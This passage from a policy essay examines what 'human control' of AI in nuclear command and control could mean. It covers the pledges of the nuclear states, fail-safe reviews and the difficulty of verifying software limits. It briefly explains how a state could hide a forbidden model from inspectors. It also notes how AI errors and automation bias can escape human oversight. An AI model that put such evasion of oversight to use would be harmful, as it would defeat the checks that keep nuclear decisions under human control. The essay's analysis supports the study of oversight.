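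The 2022 wording could cover all three, because the classifier and the summary inform the decision and the router helps both to inform and to execute it. Whether it does depends largely on the meaning of "critical", which the three governments did not define. A natural test is whether a wrong output could change what the president decides. The classifier clearly meets that test. The summary is harder to judge, because nobody can tell beforehand which routine report will matter. In the hypothetical case of the misidentified crane, the error looked minor until the president ordered crews to arm the bombers. It would be safer to count everything that reaches a nuclear conference as critical, whatever its subject.

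It is also unclear what "human control" of these tools would involve. In 2012, the Department of Defense defined a human in the loop as an operator who selects specific targets and authorizes attacks on them. That definition fits a missile but not a sensor classifier, which does not attack anything. If a classifier processes 1,000 hot spots a second, nobody can approve each result. Warning software already issues automatic alerts, so the three governments presumably did not mean that a person must approve every step.

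Requiring an operator to approve the router's changes could do harm. If a launch order had to be rerouted ten times and each change waited 20 seconds for approval, the order would arrive 200 seconds late, and Blair's timetable leaves a margin of 180 seconds at most.

| Tool | "The decision to use" | "Critical to informing and executing" | Section 1638 | A workable form of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
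| Sensor classifier | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Officers compare each alert with a second sensor |
| Briefing summary | Not covered | Covered if the summary counts as critical | Not covered | An analyst checks the summary against its sources |
| Message router | Not covered | Covered for launch orders, less clearly for conferences | Covered if it affects message validation or replaces a required human action | Commanders approve fixed limits before installation |

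The people in the last column act at different times, and only the officers act during an attack. A promise to keep a human in the loop does not specify which of these arrangements engineers should build.

### What the other nuclear states have said

The best starting point for comparing countries is *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. The network commissioned literature reviews on China, France, Russia and Britain, and brought together experts from all five NPT nuclear states. Saltini concluded that all five states had already put older kinds of AI into their NC3 systems and saw value in AI for situational awareness, early threat detection and decision support. All five accepted the idea of humans in the loop, but it was unclear how far they agreed on what it meant.

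All three uses inform a decision, so a pledge that covers only "the decision to use" permits the uses that interested these states most. But the study is three years old, and official sources had given few details, so it is better evidence of attitudes than of which systems exist.

Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. But in 2024 it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because they have no clear legal definition. The objection is reasonable, but it also suits Russia's interests, since Russia may still operate Perimeter, a system that transfers launch authority automatically. Whether human judgment plays a decisive role in such a system depends on how "decisive" is defined.

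China's November 2025 white paper goes beyond the Biden–Xi understanding. It calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. Responsibility and control are different, since a leader can be responsible for a launch that nobody could stop. Saltini reported that China was exploring AI at all levels of warfare, but this does not show what its nuclear commanders use.

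Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording leaves room for AI in those systems. France cited the joint 2022 commitment again in its report to the 2026 conference.

India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. That wording could cover moving or arming the weapons as well as using them. Pakistan supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Along with Britain, France and the United States, it endorsed a document from a 2024 summit on military AI that repeats the "informing and executing" wording. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

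More is known about American practice. According to Kimball, Admiral Correll told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped the command interpret large streams of data. His statement suggests that the rules on "informing" already matter for the command's daily work, but it does not show that AI is used in formal attack assessment or nuclear decisions.

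In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which directly addresses NC3 equipment. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which NC3 systems that use AI remain under human control and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not binding, but it asks states to explain how they will put human control into practice, which most of their own statements do not explain.

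### Is a human in the loop enough?

In their June reassessment, Scharre and Depp saw "modest progress" towards agreement on human control. They called China's agreement with the United States a valuable first step but said much work remained. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". These views are compatible. Requiring a human decision prevents a faulty program from launching weapons by itself and gives someone like Petrov a chance to doubt a warning, but it does not ensure that this person has good information or enough time.

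The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means if leaders rely on AI-written assessments, or if AI speeds up a crisis so much that people need AI to keep up. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, errors can spread undetected through complex systems whether or not a human makes the decision. Automation bias makes both problems worse.

The "human in the loop" principle does not require anyone to check the sources behind the summaries a president receives, or to tell the president about serious doubts. Rules can require both, even though presidents have always depended on other people's summaries and no rule can guarantee a well-informed president.

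Kimball proposes more specific rules, including one that would keep AI used in early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, much as the United States separated NORAD's computers from the retaliatory forces during the Cold War. This rule is clear and would cause little delay, since people already relay the judgment from one system to the other.

Another proposed rule would bar AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets, including during a war. This rule is harder to assess because "AI-assisted" could include rule-based optimization. A broad ban would stop planners from using software to remove targets that no longer exist or to replace a nuclear weapon with a conventional one. Banning only learned models that rank targets would allow most of these uses and still keep hidden value judgments out of the target list.

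Kimball also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That change may strengthen human control more than any rule about software, because it would give leaders time to question what they hear.

In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear states on how to put the principle of human control into practice. That month, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting in Italy called on governments to act, according to the Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Experts have continued to exchange ideas unofficially. For example, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take.

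### Fail-safe reviews

A government can inspect its own systems without an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. It wants new reviews to cover AI throughout the nuclear enterprise, including command and control, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

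Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it is deployed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions. Besides checking that an officer had signed the briefing summary, for instance, reviewers would have to find out which model wrote it, plant errors in the source reports and see whether the officer noticed them.

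Qualified reviewers would be hard to find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise, high security clearances and independence from the commands and companies under review.

If reviews take place every five years and a supplier updates a model every three months, the model will change 20 times between reviews. A major update should trigger a smaller review of its own. The Senate committee's draft could help by creating a repository of AI failures, unintended behavior and near misses. But it would also give new testing duties to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

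A review also accomplishes little if nobody acts on it. The Air Force had not carried out some of the recommendations made after a 1998 missile communications failure when the same fault recurred in 2010. Governments could publish how many recommendations they had received and completed without revealing their content.

### Why it is hard to verify a pledge

Lin doubts that inspectors could verify limits on software. A site could easily hide a forbidden model by deleting it before an inspection and restoring it afterwards, since a one-gigabyte model takes eight seconds to copy over a gigabit-per-second link.

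Inspectors would also have to know where to look. Suppose the United States had 250 nuclear command systems, five of which ran a forbidden model, and foreign inspectors could examine ten at random. They would miss all five about 81 percent of the time, even if they could always recognize the model. Examining every system would improve their chances but would also show a potential enemy how to deceive the warning software or attack the links.

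Cryptographic fingerprints could help a little. A state could give inspectors the fingerprint of an approved file and later show that the file had not changed, without revealing its contents. But this would not show that the warning system was running that file or that no other program was influencing the result.

Physical arrangements are easier to check. Inspectors could see whether a cable connects a warning computer to a launch system, although someone could connect one after they left. Kimball suggests that states report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear command systems, and on their safeguards, to a standing group of government experts. States could lie in these reports, but a detailed lie is riskier than a vague one because more people have to support it and foreign intelligence agencies have more claims to test.

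Most leaders want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, so they have little reason to cheat on a promise to do so, and verifying it matters less. But a government might believe that breaking limits on AI in warning or planning would give it a real military advantage, and its rivals would probably not find out. The broader wording, which includes these limits, therefore addresses more of the danger but is harder to trust.

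Statements about human control can still be useful even if nobody can inspect the computers to verify them. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing. A credible explanation of who confirms a warning of attack might ease that fear.

### The case for broad pledges and for specific rules

The best argument for broad pledges is that states can agree on them. The 2026 NPT conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, yet all five NPT nuclear states have endorsed some form of human control, as have India and Pakistan. They could do so without revealing secret equipment or settling their disagreements about the size of their arsenals.

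Broad wording also lasts longer. In 2023, Saltini proposed a moratorium on high-risk models in NC3. A list of that year's language models would now be obsolete, which is why Saltini wanted a scoring system for risk instead. A broad pledge can also cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, whereas officials may treat anything missing from a detailed list as permitted.

Engineers cannot test a program against "human control" until someone specifies who must control what, and when. The answers depend on the program's function, so they differ for the classifier, the summary and the router. A buyer could satisfy a vague rule by adding a button for an officer to press, even if the officer had no way to judge what they were approving.

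Broad pledges work better between rivals, who cannot inspect each other's software and mainly need to rule out automatic launch. Within a country, the government can examine its own systems and refuse to buy software that doesn't comply, so specific rules work better there. Congress could, for example, forbid any program to disconnect the secretary of defense from a nuclear conference while a working link remains. Engineers could test a router against that rule before installing it, and no foreign government would have to agree to the rule.
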